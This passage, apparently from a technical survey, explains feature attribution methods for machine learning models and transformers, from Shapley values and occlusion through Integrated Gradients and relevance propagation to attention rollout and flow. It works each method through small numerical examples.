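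Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare the two on a model from the previous section, f = x1, which ignores x2. In their data, the two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the subset values are:

| Known features | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
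| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional Shapley values are (1/2, 0), while the conditional ones are (1/4, 1/4) because knowing x2 reveals x1. The gap can be wider for output B. Its interventional scores are (1/2, −1/2), but x1 − x2 is always zero in this data, so all four conditional values are zero and both features get a conditional score of zero.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version, but KernelSHAP uses the interventional one as an approximation that assumes independence. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right definition. In their view, the model's inputs cause its output, and we can set one input without changing the others even when the features are statistically dependent, so v(S) is the result of an experiment on the model. Covert and colleagues defend the conditional version. They interpret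 v(S) as a prediction made from only the features in S, and proved that, given the data distribution, only the conditional average keeps such predictions consistent with the laws of probability.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the application. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and simulated applicants who changed their highest-scoring features to the average. The predicted risk fell much faster when the features were chosen by interventional scores than by conditional ones. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model like theirs, a feature's interventional score equals the change in the model's output from setting that feature to its average. The result still shows that conditional scores are a poor guide for someone who wants to change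 the model's decision, since they can give credit to features the model never uses.

The same property can help in scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them, then fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40, because these scores also credited correlated genes that the model had left out.

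### Inputs unlike the training data

In Janzing and colleagues' example, interventional removal runs the model on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. A photograph with a grey square or a sentence with a missing word may be just as unlike the training data. The model's output may then change because the input is strange rather than because information was removed. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, argues that outputs for such implausible inputs have little practical relevance.

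Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, so the models f = x1 and g = x2 make identical predictions. Interventional removal still gives all the credit to x1 for f and to x2 for g. These scores differ only because the method evaluates the models on inputs where x1 and x2 differ, which never occur in the data. Conditional removal gives both models the same scores.

One reply is that f and g really do differ, because editing x1 alone changes the output of f but not of g. This matters to an auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature. The objection is stronger when the aim is to explain how the model behaves on ordinary inputs.

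A more practical reply is to choose realistic replacements. Changing only "Palm" in "Palm Coast" may produce a city that doesn't exist, so Miglani and colleagues recommend replacing the whole name with another city, such as Seattle. "Seattle, FL" would still be odd, so they also let users replace the city and state together. The score then measures only the effect of this place compared with Seattle, rather than how much the place mattered in general.

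For images, a generative model can fill the removed region with plausible content. Covert and colleagues cite work in which this improved occlusion and LIME on several measures. But a good generator may redraw what the method removed. If it restores a dog's covered ear, the output will hardly change, and the ear will score close to zero even if the classifier used it.

Conditional removal avoids implausible inputs in principle, but it requires estimating how the missing features depend on every possible set of known ones. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found the resulting scores highly sensitive to sparse data. Researchers have since tried many ways to estimate the missing features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for example, uses large pretrained models for tabular data.

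Another option is to hide random features during training, which teaches the model to treat a zero as missing. This doesn't help with an existing model, but one can train a second model, called a surrogate, to match the original's outputs when some features are hidden. Errors in the surrogate then carry over into the scores. Deletion tests, which check scores by removing highly ranked features, also create unnatural inputs.

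### The cost in forward passes

Occlusion needs one forward pass (one run of the model) for each feature, plus one for the intact input. Exact Shapley values need the output for all 2^d subsets of d features, which is 1,024 subsets for ten features and more than a million for twenty. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about twenty features. Averaging over 100 replacement values for each subset multiplies the number of forward passes by 100. For models built from decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm avoids the exponential growth by using the structure of the trees.

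LIME's running time depends on the number of samples and the speed of the model. In tests by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016, LIME used 5,000 samples to explain a prediction by 1,000 decision trees in less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction by the Inception image classifier took about ten minutes.

Longer prompts require more forward passes. If the model's response is fixed, one forward pass over the prompt and response gives the log-probability of the response. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, occlusion takes 2,001 passes. Estimating Shapley values takes about 2,000 passes for each random order, and a good estimate needs many orders. If the prompt has 40 sentences, treating each sentence as one feature reduces occlusion to 41 passes, but the scores no longer show which words within a sentence mattered.

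Miglani and colleagues studied a prompt that contained four labelled film reviews, followed by a favourable review for the model to classify. They treated each labelled review, rather than each token, as one feature, which gives sixteen possible subsets. All four reviews had negative Shapley values for the answer "Positive", and the lowest, −0.28, was for "I loved it, it was an amazing story!". A single prompt does not show that examples generally reduce a model's confidence, but the pattern would have been harder to see in token-by-token scores.

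*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) applies conditional removal to single tokens. The method replaces a prompt token with each token in the vocabulary and averages the probability of the response, weighting each replacement by its probability under the model given the rest of the prompt. The score is the logarithm of the response's original probability divided by this average. The weighting limits the effect of unrealistic prompts, and the method needs no separate generator. But the exact average covers the whole vocabulary for each prompt token, which limits its speed. The method also requires the model's token probabilities, which are easy to obtain when the model runs locally but not through every commercial interface.

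Even occlusion is awkward when an interface returns only text. One can delete a sentence from the prompt and query the model again, but then has to judge how much the new response differs and whether it would have varied anyway. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei et al., 2026) avoids these queries by training two networks in advance. The first, a surrogate, is trained on prompts and responses collected from the language model to tell genuine pairs from mismatched ones. The second, the interpreter, is trained to select prompt sentences that the surrogate scores as a good match for a chosen sentence of the response, and to leave out those that match it poorly.

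After this training, an explanation takes one pass through the interpreter and no queries to the language model. Rezaee and colleagues report that the explanations are competitive in quality with those from other methods. However, the interpreter learns mainly which sentences tend to go together, and a prompt sentence can match the response without having influenced it. They describe the results as observational rather than causal. Their training procedure can include occasional queries with parts of the prompt removed, which makes the interpreter reflect the language model's actual behaviour more closely but requires more computation.

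## How do gradients and relevance propagation assign scores?

Gradient and relevance-propagation methods work backward through the network from the target and score all the input features together. They require access to the model's weights and activations, but the number of passes does not grow with the number of features. Perturbation-based methods, by contrast, have to run the model again for every change they test.

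### The gradient as a very small perturbation

Occlusion removes a feature completely. The gradient score is the slope of the target instead, which measures the effect of a tiny change in the feature:

a_i = ∂f/∂x_i

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, call a heatmap of these slopes a sensitivity map.

In the running example, the slopes of output B, x1 − x2, are 1 and −1 everywhere. Output A, min(1, x1 + x2), is flat at (1, 1), so both its slopes are zero there. At (0.3, 0.3), both would be 1. The zeros correctly describe the effect of tiny changes, but they don't show that the inputs raised A from 0 to 1. This problem, which researchers call saturation, occurs when the function has levelled off at the input.

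Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, or by its distance from a baseline x′ if the baseline is not zero:

a_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i

This product estimates the change in output that occlusion would measure. The two would be equal if the slope stayed the same all the way to the baseline. The estimate is exact for B, where it gives (1, −1). For A it gives (0, 0), because the slopes are zero and multiplying them by the input still gives zero.

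Multiplying the gradient by the input also has side effects in images. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0, black pixels always score zero, so the heatmap for a correctly classified black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball. The product can also look sharper than the gradient simply because the photograph has sharp edges.

### One score per pixel or token

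A colour pixel has three slopes, one per channel, and a token has one for each dimension of its embedding, so they must be combined to give each pixel or token a single score. Wang and colleagues describe an early method for pixels that takes the largest of the three absolute values. This discards the sign, which can make sense for photographs. Smilkov and colleagues explain that brightening a ball may lower the score for "ball" if the ball is dark against a bright background, and raise it if the ball is light against a dark one. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white.

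For tokens, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares two norms of the gradient with the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. Suppose a token has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (3, −4).

| Reduction | Calculation | Score for f | Score for −f |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 3 + 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Squared L2 norm | 9 + 16 | 25 | 25 |
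| Dot product | 2·3 + 1·(−4) | 2 | −2 |

The norm of a token's gradient measures how sensitive the target is to small changes in the token's embedding, but discards the direction of the effect. If the target is the logit for "is" minus the logit for "are", the norms stay the same when we swap the two words, so they cannot show which verb a token supports. The choice of norm can also change the ranking of tokens. A gradient of (2, 2) ranks above (3, 0) by the L1 norm, 4 to 3, but below it by the squared L2 norm, 8 to 9.

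The dot product of the gradient and the embedding is gradient times input, summed over the dimensions. It keeps the sign, but measures only how the output changes when the whole embedding grows or shrinks. With the embedding (1, 1) and the gradient (3, −3), the dot product is zero, although replacing the token with one whose embedding lies in another direction could change the output considerably.

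### SmoothGrad

Sensitivity maps for images usually look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over regions that seem unimportant. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image a very short distance, too little for a person to see any difference, and found that the slopes for a single pixel fluctuated sharply along the way. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient over n copies of the input with random noise added:

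a_i = (1/n) Σ_k ∂f/∂x_i at x + noise_k

The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In tests, a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. The tests relied on visual inspection of about 200 images, so the results show that the maps look more coherent, not that they describe the model better.

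The average slope over noisy copies of an input equals the slope of the average output over those copies, so SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a blurred version of the model, up to sampling error. Blurring removes small fluctuations, but it does little about saturation unless the noise is large enough to reach the sloping part of the function. For output A at (1, 1), with σ = 0.15, only about one copy in a million has inputs that add up to less than 1, so the scores remain practically zero.

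### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by measuring slopes along the whole way from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score as

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from x′ to x. The integral is the average slope along that line. For output A with the baseline (0, 0), the point is (α, α) and A equals min(1, 2α). The slope with respect to each input is 1 until α reaches 1/2 and 0 after that, so both averages are 1/2 and the scores are (1/2, 1/2).

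The scores satisfy completeness, and the proof takes one line:

Σ_i IG_i = ∫₀¹ Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∂f/∂x_i dα = ∫₀¹ (d/dα) f(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα = f(x) − f(x′)

The middle step uses the chain rule, and the last uses the fundamental theorem of calculus. Isolated kinks, such as those of ReLUs, do not affect the result.

Software approximates the integral by averaging the slope at m points. With five equally spaced points on the line for A (α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), the slope is 1 at two of them, so each score is 0.4. The total is then 0.8 instead of 1, so five points are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the total against its correct value in this way. They found that 20 to 300 points usually brought it within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

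Ancona and colleagues show that an occlusion score is also an average slope. Removing x1 alone moves the point from (1, 1) to (0, 1). Output A is flat along that line, so occlusion gives x1 a score of 0. Integrated Gradients gives it 1/2 because it moves both inputs at once and so crosses the sloping region.

Other paths from baseline to input also satisfy completeness. One can change the features one at a time, and averaging the resulting scores over all possible orders gives the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always treats symmetric features alike, but averages over several paths can do so too. For min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives x1 all the credit because x1 is the smaller value along the whole line, while the Shapley value gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues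 concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

Integrated Gradients exposed a flaw in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. Several atoms received identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. The network's design did not fully combine atom features with bond features, so it could not distinguish these atoms.

### How the baseline moves the scores

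The table shows Integrated Gradients for output A at the same input, (1, 1), with four different baselines.

| Baseline | A at the baseline | Score for x1 | Score for x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row satisfies completeness, but x2's score is twice x1's in the second row and half of x1's in the third. A feature scores higher when its value is further from its baseline. At the baseline (1, 0), the function has already levelled off, so there is no change in output to explain.

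Sundararajan and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline that contains no signal and at which the target is close to zero. Without the first condition, the baseline could be a picture of a microscope, altered slightly until its score for "elephant" was zero, and the microscope would then leave traces in the explanation of an elephant picture. They use a black image for photographs and an embedding of all zeros for text. No token has that embedding, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings.

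With a black image as the baseline, black pixels score zero, as they do with gradient times input, because they equal their baseline value. The line from the baseline to the input also passes through darkened versions of the picture. If the model's output levels off early along this line, as it did for most images in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, most of the credit comes from the model's response to very dark pictures, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

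Averaging the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data, which Sarpong and Commey list among the common options, makes the scores depend less on any one baseline. They then add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines, so they explain how this input differs from typical ones. Arras and colleagues left Integrated Gradients out of their comparison partly because a user has no criterion for tuning the baseline without a known correct explanation.

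### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, divides the target's value among the units of the network, one layer at a time. The most common version, the ε-rule, works as follows:

1. Give the target's output unit a relevance equal to its value, f(x), and all other output units a relevance of zero.
2. For each unit j, calculate what each unit i in the layer below contributed to it: z_ij = x_i w_ij. The sum of these contributions and the bias is z_j.
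3. Share unit j's relevance in proportion to the contributions, and add up what each unit i receives: R_i = Σ_j [z_ij / (z_j ± ε)] · R_j. The small number ε, which takes the sign of z_j, prevents division by zero.
4. Pass relevance through activation functions such as ReLU unchanged.
5. Repeat until the relevance reaches the input.

For example, a network without biases could have two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and the output 2·h1 − h2. At the input (2, 1), the hidden values are 3 and 1, and the output is 5. The hidden units contribute 6 and −1 to the output, so these are their relevances. The inputs supply 2/3 and 1/3 of h1, so they receive 4 and 2 of its relevance. They contribute 2 and −1 to h2, whose value is 1, so they receive −2 and 1 of its relevance. The final scores are 4 − 2 = 2 for x1 and 2 + 1 = 3 for x2.

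The relevance adds up to 5 in every layer. This property, called conservation, is stricter than completeness, which applies only to the input scores. It also has no baseline term, because LRP divides f(x) itself. Biases also receive a share of the relevance, which is not passed on to the input. As Arras and colleagues note, the input scores therefore add up exactly to the logit only if every bias is zero.

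In the running example, the network for output A computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). At (1, 1), the ReLU returns 0, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the bias. The bias therefore absorbs all the relevance, and both inputs receive zero. Smilkov and colleagues list LRP among the methods that try to address saturation, but the ε-rule doesn't address it here.

The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions, which reduces the noise that arises when large positive and negative terms nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 2 and −1 to a unit with a relevance of 1, the ε-rule assigns them relevances of 2 and −1, while the γ-rule with γ = 1 assigns them 4/3 and −1/3. Both rules conserve the total, so conservation alone cannot determine which is right.

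### DeepLIFT and the known equivalences

DeepLIFT combines backward propagation with a baseline. It runs the network on both the input x and the baseline x′, records how much each unit's value differs between the two runs, and divides the difference in the target among the differences in the layer below. Each input's score is therefore its share of the change in a unit's value, rather than its share of the value itself as in LRP.

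Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT's original rule and the ε-rule both amount to backpropagation with another factor in place of the slope g′ of each activation function g. In the table, z is the value that enters the activation function, and z̄ is the corresponding value for the baseline.

| Method | Factor at each activation | Multiplied by | Scores for output A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | g′(z) | x_i | (0, 0) |
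| LRP, ε-rule | g(z)/z | x_i | (0, 0) |
| DeepLIFT | (g(z) − g(z̄))/(z − z̄) | x_i − x′_i | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Integrated Gradients | g′(z), with the gradient averaged along the path | x_i − x′_i | (1/2, 1/2) |

For a ReLU, g(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, the same as the slope. The ε-rule therefore equals gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. In the hidden-unit example, the output near (2, 1) is x1 + 3·x2, and both methods give scores of 2 and 3. If a network has no biases and g(0) = 0, the ε-rule also matches DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero. With a sigmoid activation, g(0) is 1/2, so g(z)/z becomes very large near zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that the scores then concentrated on a few features.

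DeepLIFT handles output A correctly because its factor is the ReLU's average slope between the baseline and the actual input, rather than its slope at the actual input alone. The ReLU's input falls from 1 at the baseline to −1, and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the factor is 1/2. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, and in tests by Ancona and colleagues it usually approximated Integrated Gradients well.

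DeepLIFT's scores can depend on how a network computes its function. An example adapted from Sundararajan and colleagues uses two networks that always give the same output, ReLU(x1 − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)). At (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second, while Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. LRP in general can also give different scores for networks that compute the same function, although its ε-rule does not in ReLU networks because gradients do not.

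DeepLIFT has a more serious problem when a network multiplies two computed values. Ancona and colleagues show that the method no longer satisfies completeness in this case, and that it failed to produce meaningful scores for recurrent networks with multiplicative gates. Transformers also multiply computed values, in every attention layer.

### What goes wrong in transformers

An attention head multiplies each value vector by an attention weight, and both depend on the input. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, their product is 2. Gradient times input multiplies each factor by its gradient, giving 0.5·4 for the weight and 4·0.5 for the value. These scores add up to 4, so the head passes back twice the relevance it received. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that, for a whole attention head, the error depends on how the scores that determine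 the attention weights vary together with the token representations. The explanation therefore overstates the influence of some heads and understates that of others.

Normalisation layers have the opposite effect. They subtract the average from a set of values and divide by the standard deviation, so doubling all the values leaves the result almost unchanged. The gradient-times-input scores add up to the slope of the target as all the values are scaled up together, so their sum is close to zero. Ali and colleagues show that the layer passes on only a fraction ε/(ε + variance) of the relevance, where ε here is the small constant in the layer's own formula. With a variance of 1 and an ε of one millionth, almost all the relevance is lost.

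Skip (residual) connections are additions, so the ε-rule applies to them directly and conserves the total relevance. But individual scores can become very large. If a token's existing representation has the value 10 in some dimension and the layer adds −9, the result is 1. The ε-rule then splits a relevance of 1 into 10 for the existing representation and −9 for the update, which makes both parts look far more important than the result.

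Ali and colleagues fix relevance propagation through attention and normalisation layers by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. This makes both layers linear, so the ordinary rule applies. To implement it, one marks these terms as constants in the code and runs gradient times input, which takes no longer than before. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

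The drawback is that CP-LRP passes no relevance through the attention weights, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains, so its scores don't reflect how the model computed those weights. Suppose one word in a question only determines which name in a document the model attends to. CP-LRP assigns relevance to the name, but not to the word for helping to select it.

### AttnLRP and its successors

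*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) propagates relevance through the attention weights as well as the values. It splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors, which is also the Shapley solution with a baseline of zero. In the example above, the weight and the value each receive 1, whereas CP-LRP assigns 2 to the value and 0 to the weight.

The relevance of the attention weights then has to pass backward through the softmax. If s_i is the i-th attention weight and q_i the raw score from which the softmax computed it, the rule is

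R(q_i) = q_i · (R(s_i) − s_i Σ_j R(s_j))

This is gradient times input for the softmax alone, and it does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues justify the exception by noting that a softmax returns equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output acts like a bias. Two earlier methods that force conservation at this step proved unstable. In explaining an answer about Mount Everest, they produced scores of up to about 10^15, while AttnLRP's scores stayed between −4 and 4. For normalisation, AttnLRP keeps Ali and colleagues' solution.

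To compare methods, Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens in order of their scores, once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest, and measured the gap between the two output curves. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia text with LLaMA 2-7b, the gap was 10.93 for AttnLRP, 7.85 for CP-LRP, 4.05 for Integrated Gradients and 0.18 for gradient times input. Integrated Gradients used only 20 points along its path, so the comparison may understate its performance.

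The attention rules mattered much less for a vision transformer, where nearly all the improvement came from changing how the linear layers share relevance. Switching CP-LRP from the ε-rule to the γ-rule in those layers raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06. AttnLRP, also with the γ-rule, scored 6.19.

Arras and colleagues tested the methods on a task where grammar suggests the right answer. The target was the logit for a verb's correct form, singular or plural, minus the logit for the other form. The table shows how often at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject.

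| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (norm) | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP beat CP-LRP on BERT and Llama but not on GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. Gradient times input did no better than random scores on GPT-2, even though it keeps the sign, which the norm discards. The test assumes that a model relied on the subject if it picked the right verb form, so a method could score lower for correctly showing that the model used another word.

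Later work extends these rules to parts of the network they leave out. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) notes that many transformers add a position vector to each token's embedding, so counting only the token's share loses relevance. It also assigns relevance to positions, and adds rules for models that encode position inside the attention layers. *MambaLRP* (Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) extends LRP to Mamba, an architecture that processes sequences without attention. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for elementary operations rather than types of layer, so a new architecture built from the same operations needs no new rules.

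Researchers have not settled whether relevance should pass through the attention weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes DAVE, a recent method for vision transformers that again treats the attention weights and the normalisation as constants and follows only the value vectors.

### Between perturbation and information flow

All these methods can substitute for perturbation while using less computation. LRP, for instance, needs only one forward and one backward pass. But a slope may poorly predict the effect of a real change. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) warn of this for internal components. Their method, which learns from actual interventions, outperformed gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP on a benchmark for finding the components that cause a model's behaviour.

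Relevance propagation also scores every hidden unit on its way to the input. *RelP* (2025) uses these scores to locate the components responsible for a behaviour. Achtibat and colleagues used such scores to examine why the language model Phi-1.5 continued "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". A neuron in layer 17 stood out, and the texts that activated it most were about cold temperatures. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model's continuation placed ice bears in a candy store. Because they changed both neurons at once, the result doesn't show how much the layer 17 neuron contributed.

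Like information-flow-based methods, relevance propagation traces paths through the layers, but it starts from a chosen output. If a hidden layer holds copies of x1 and x2, then at the input (3, 1) the copies receive relevance 3 and −1 from output B and none from output A. The scores may still depend only weakly on which output is chosen, and some methods that alter the backward pass give similar heatmaps for different classes.

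*LIG* (2026) combines the two approaches by applying Integrated Gradients inside a transformer, one layer at a time. At each layer, it reduces a token's new representation to a single number and scores how much each token in the layer below contributed to that number. Completeness ensures that these scores add up to the number's change from the baseline, a property similar to conservation in LRP.

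## How do methods that trace information flow assign scores?

Methods that trace information flow also work through a transformer one layer at a time, but most do not use gradients. They estimate which parts of the input reached the representation from which the model computes its output.

For each layer, such a method computes a matrix C whose entry c_ij measures how much token j's representation contributed to token i's new representation. It then combines these matrices into one matrix R, whose entry r_ij relates token i's final representation to input token j. The scores are usually the row of R for the classification token in a classifier, or for the last position in a language model. The calculation does not use the weights that turn that token's final representation into logits.

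### Attention weights as scores

The simplest choice is c_ij = a_ij, the attention weight, usually averaged over the heads of a layer. The forward pass has already computed these weights, and each token's weights add up to 1, so they look like shares.

The attention weights in a single layer can't serve as scores for the input tokens. From the second layer on, attention operates on representations that already mix several tokens, so a large weight on position 5 doesn't necessarily mean that the word at position 5 mattered. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) examined the weights in a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. In the paper's examples, the weights were almost uniform above the third layer, where the representations may all carry similar information. Methods that trace information flow try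 to account for this mixing by following the weights back through the layers below.

A second problem is that, within each layer, token j's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Several methods therefore replace the weight with a better measure of the contribution.

### Norms of the weighted vectors

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, start from an exact formula for what the attention step and its residual connection produce:

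y_i = LN(x_i + b + Σ_j Σ_h a^h_ij W_O^h W_V^h x_j)

Here x_j is token j's representation as it enters the layer. For each head h, W_V^h is the matrix that produces the value vector and W_O^h the matrix that multiplies the head's result. The separate x_i is the residual connection, b is a bias, and LN is layer normalisation. If one treats the standard deviation inside the normalisation as a constant, everything else is linear, and the formula becomes a sum with one vector per token:

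y_i = Σ_j T_i(x_j) + constant

The vector T_i(x_j) is the part of y_i that came from token j. For j = i, it also includes what the residual connection carried over.

Kobayashi and colleagues, who introduced this decomposition in 2021, measure each contribution by the length of its vector:

c_ij = ‖T_i(x_j)‖₂

Their earlier version, from 2020, used only the length of the weighted value vectors, without the residual connection or normalisation. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) recounts that they found frequent tokens with large attention weights tended to have short value vectors. The attention weight therefore overstates how much these tokens contribute, and using the length of the weighted vector corrects for this.

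The norm also gives the same scores for networks P and Q, which computed output B with different attention weights, but it discards the minus sign of x2's contribution.

### Distance to the result: ALTI

Ferrando and colleagues replaced the Euclidean norm in their method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), for two reasons. First, the norm measures only length, but two vectors of the same length can affect a sum very differently depending on their direction. Second, transformer representations often have a few dimensions with extremely large values, which dominate the norm because it squares every value.

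ALTI measures how close each token's vector is to the result, using the Manhattan distance, which adds up absolute differences:

d_ij = ‖y_i − T_i(x_j)‖₁

c_ij = max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − d_ij) / Σ_k max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − d_ik)

The closer the vector is to y_i, the higher the score. A vector scores zero if it is further from y_i than the zero vector is. The division makes each token's scores add up to 1, as attention weights do.

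### Value zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* proposes a small perturbation inside the layer instead of a decomposition. Value zeroing sets token j's value vector to zero in every head, runs the rest of the layer, and compares token i's new representation with the original:

c_ij = 1 − cos(x̃_i without j, x̃_i)

Here x̃_i is token i's representation at the end of the layer, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The method allows other distances, but the paper uses this one throughout because earlier work found it suitable for text models.

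Value zeroing changes only token j's value vector. The attention weights stay the same, and the residual connection still carries token j's own representation. Removing that representation altogether would also change the attention weights, so the comparison would no longer be about the mixing in the original run. Scoring a layer requires rerunning it once for each token.

A small example shows how the four measures differ. Suppose a token attends to three others through a single head, with the residual connection, normalisation and feedforward step left out. The weighted vectors add up to (2, 2).

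| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector before weighting | (12, 4) | (−4, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Attention weight | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Weighted vector | (3, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Norm | 3.16 | 1 | 1 |
| ALTI | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Value zeroing | 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Attention ranks token 3 first, while the other measures all rank token 1 first because its vector is much longer. The norm gives tokens 2 and 3 the same score. ALTI separates them because token 2's vector points away from the result, but it gives token 2 the same score as a token that contributed nothing, even though the sum would have been (3, 2) without token 2.

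Value zeroing captures that effect, but the cosine ignores changes in length. If two tokens supplied identical vectors and nothing else entered the sum, removing either one would halve the result without changing its direction, so both would score zero. Occlusion likewise gives zero to both inputs of output A.

### Attention rollout

The simplest way to combine the matrices from each layer is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed for attention weights. ALTI and value zeroing later used it to combine their own scores.

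Rollout treats each entry as the proportion of information that passes from one token to another. Multiplying the proportions along a path through the layers gives the share that arrives by that path, and adding up all the paths between an input token and a final token gives the score. Matrix multiplication does both steps at once:

R = A_L · A_(L−1) · ... · A_1

The last layer's matrix is on the left. The order matters, because multiplying the matrices the other way round would generally give different scores.

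To account for the residual connection, Abnar and Zuidema add the identity matrix I, in which each token contributes only to itself, and then halve the sum so that each row still adds up to 1:

A = 0.5 · W + 0.5 · I

Here W is the matrix of attention weights. Suppose a transformer has two tokens and two layers, with these weights:

| | Attention weights W | Averaged with the identity, A |
|---|---|---|
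| Layer 1 | [[0.8, 0.2], [0.4, 0.6]] | [[0.9, 0.1], [0.2, 0.8]] |
| Layer 2 | [[0.5, 0.5], [0.1, 0.9]] | [[0.75, 0.25], [0.05, 0.95]] |

The first token's final representation takes 0.75 from its own layer-1 representation, of which 0.9 came from input token 1, and 0.25 from the second token's layer-1 representation, of which 0.2 came from input token 1. Its scores are therefore

- for input token 1: 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.2 = 0.725
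- for input token 2: 0.75 · 0.1 + 0.25 · 0.8 = 0.275

For the second token's final representation, the same calculation gives (0.235, 0.765).

### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, uses the same matrices but treats each entry as a capacity, the most that a connection can carry. An input token's score is the maximum flow between it and the chosen final representation. This is the largest amount that could pass between them within those capacities if whatever enters an intermediate token must also leave it.

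A path can carry no more than its smallest entry, so its weight is the minimum of its entries rather than their product. In the example, two paths connect the first token's final representation to input token 1. The path through the first token in layer 1 can carry 0.75 and the path through the second can carry 0.2, so the score for input token 1 is their sum, 0.95. For input token 2, the corresponding paths can carry 0.1 and 0.25, so its score is 0.35.

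With more layers, several paths may share a connection, so the total flow may be less than the sum of what each path could carry alone. Finding the most they can carry together requires a maximum-flow algorithm.

The attention flow scores add up to 1.3 because the method calculates each token's maximum separately, as if the other token were not using the pipes. Abnar and Zuidema describe rollout as stricter because it passes information on in exactly the given proportions, while attention flow computes the most that could have got through. In their examples, attention flow spread its scores over a set of strongly attended tokens, and rollout's scores were more focused.

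The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need. For d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema estimate O(d·n²) steps for rollout and O(d²·n⁴) for attention flow. With 12 layers and 100 tokens, these expressions come to 120,000 and about 14 billion. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies the rollout figure by 4 and the attention flow figure by 16. The rollout estimate applies to tracing a single final token, which means multiplying one row by each matrix in turn. Multiplying the full matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ steps per layer.

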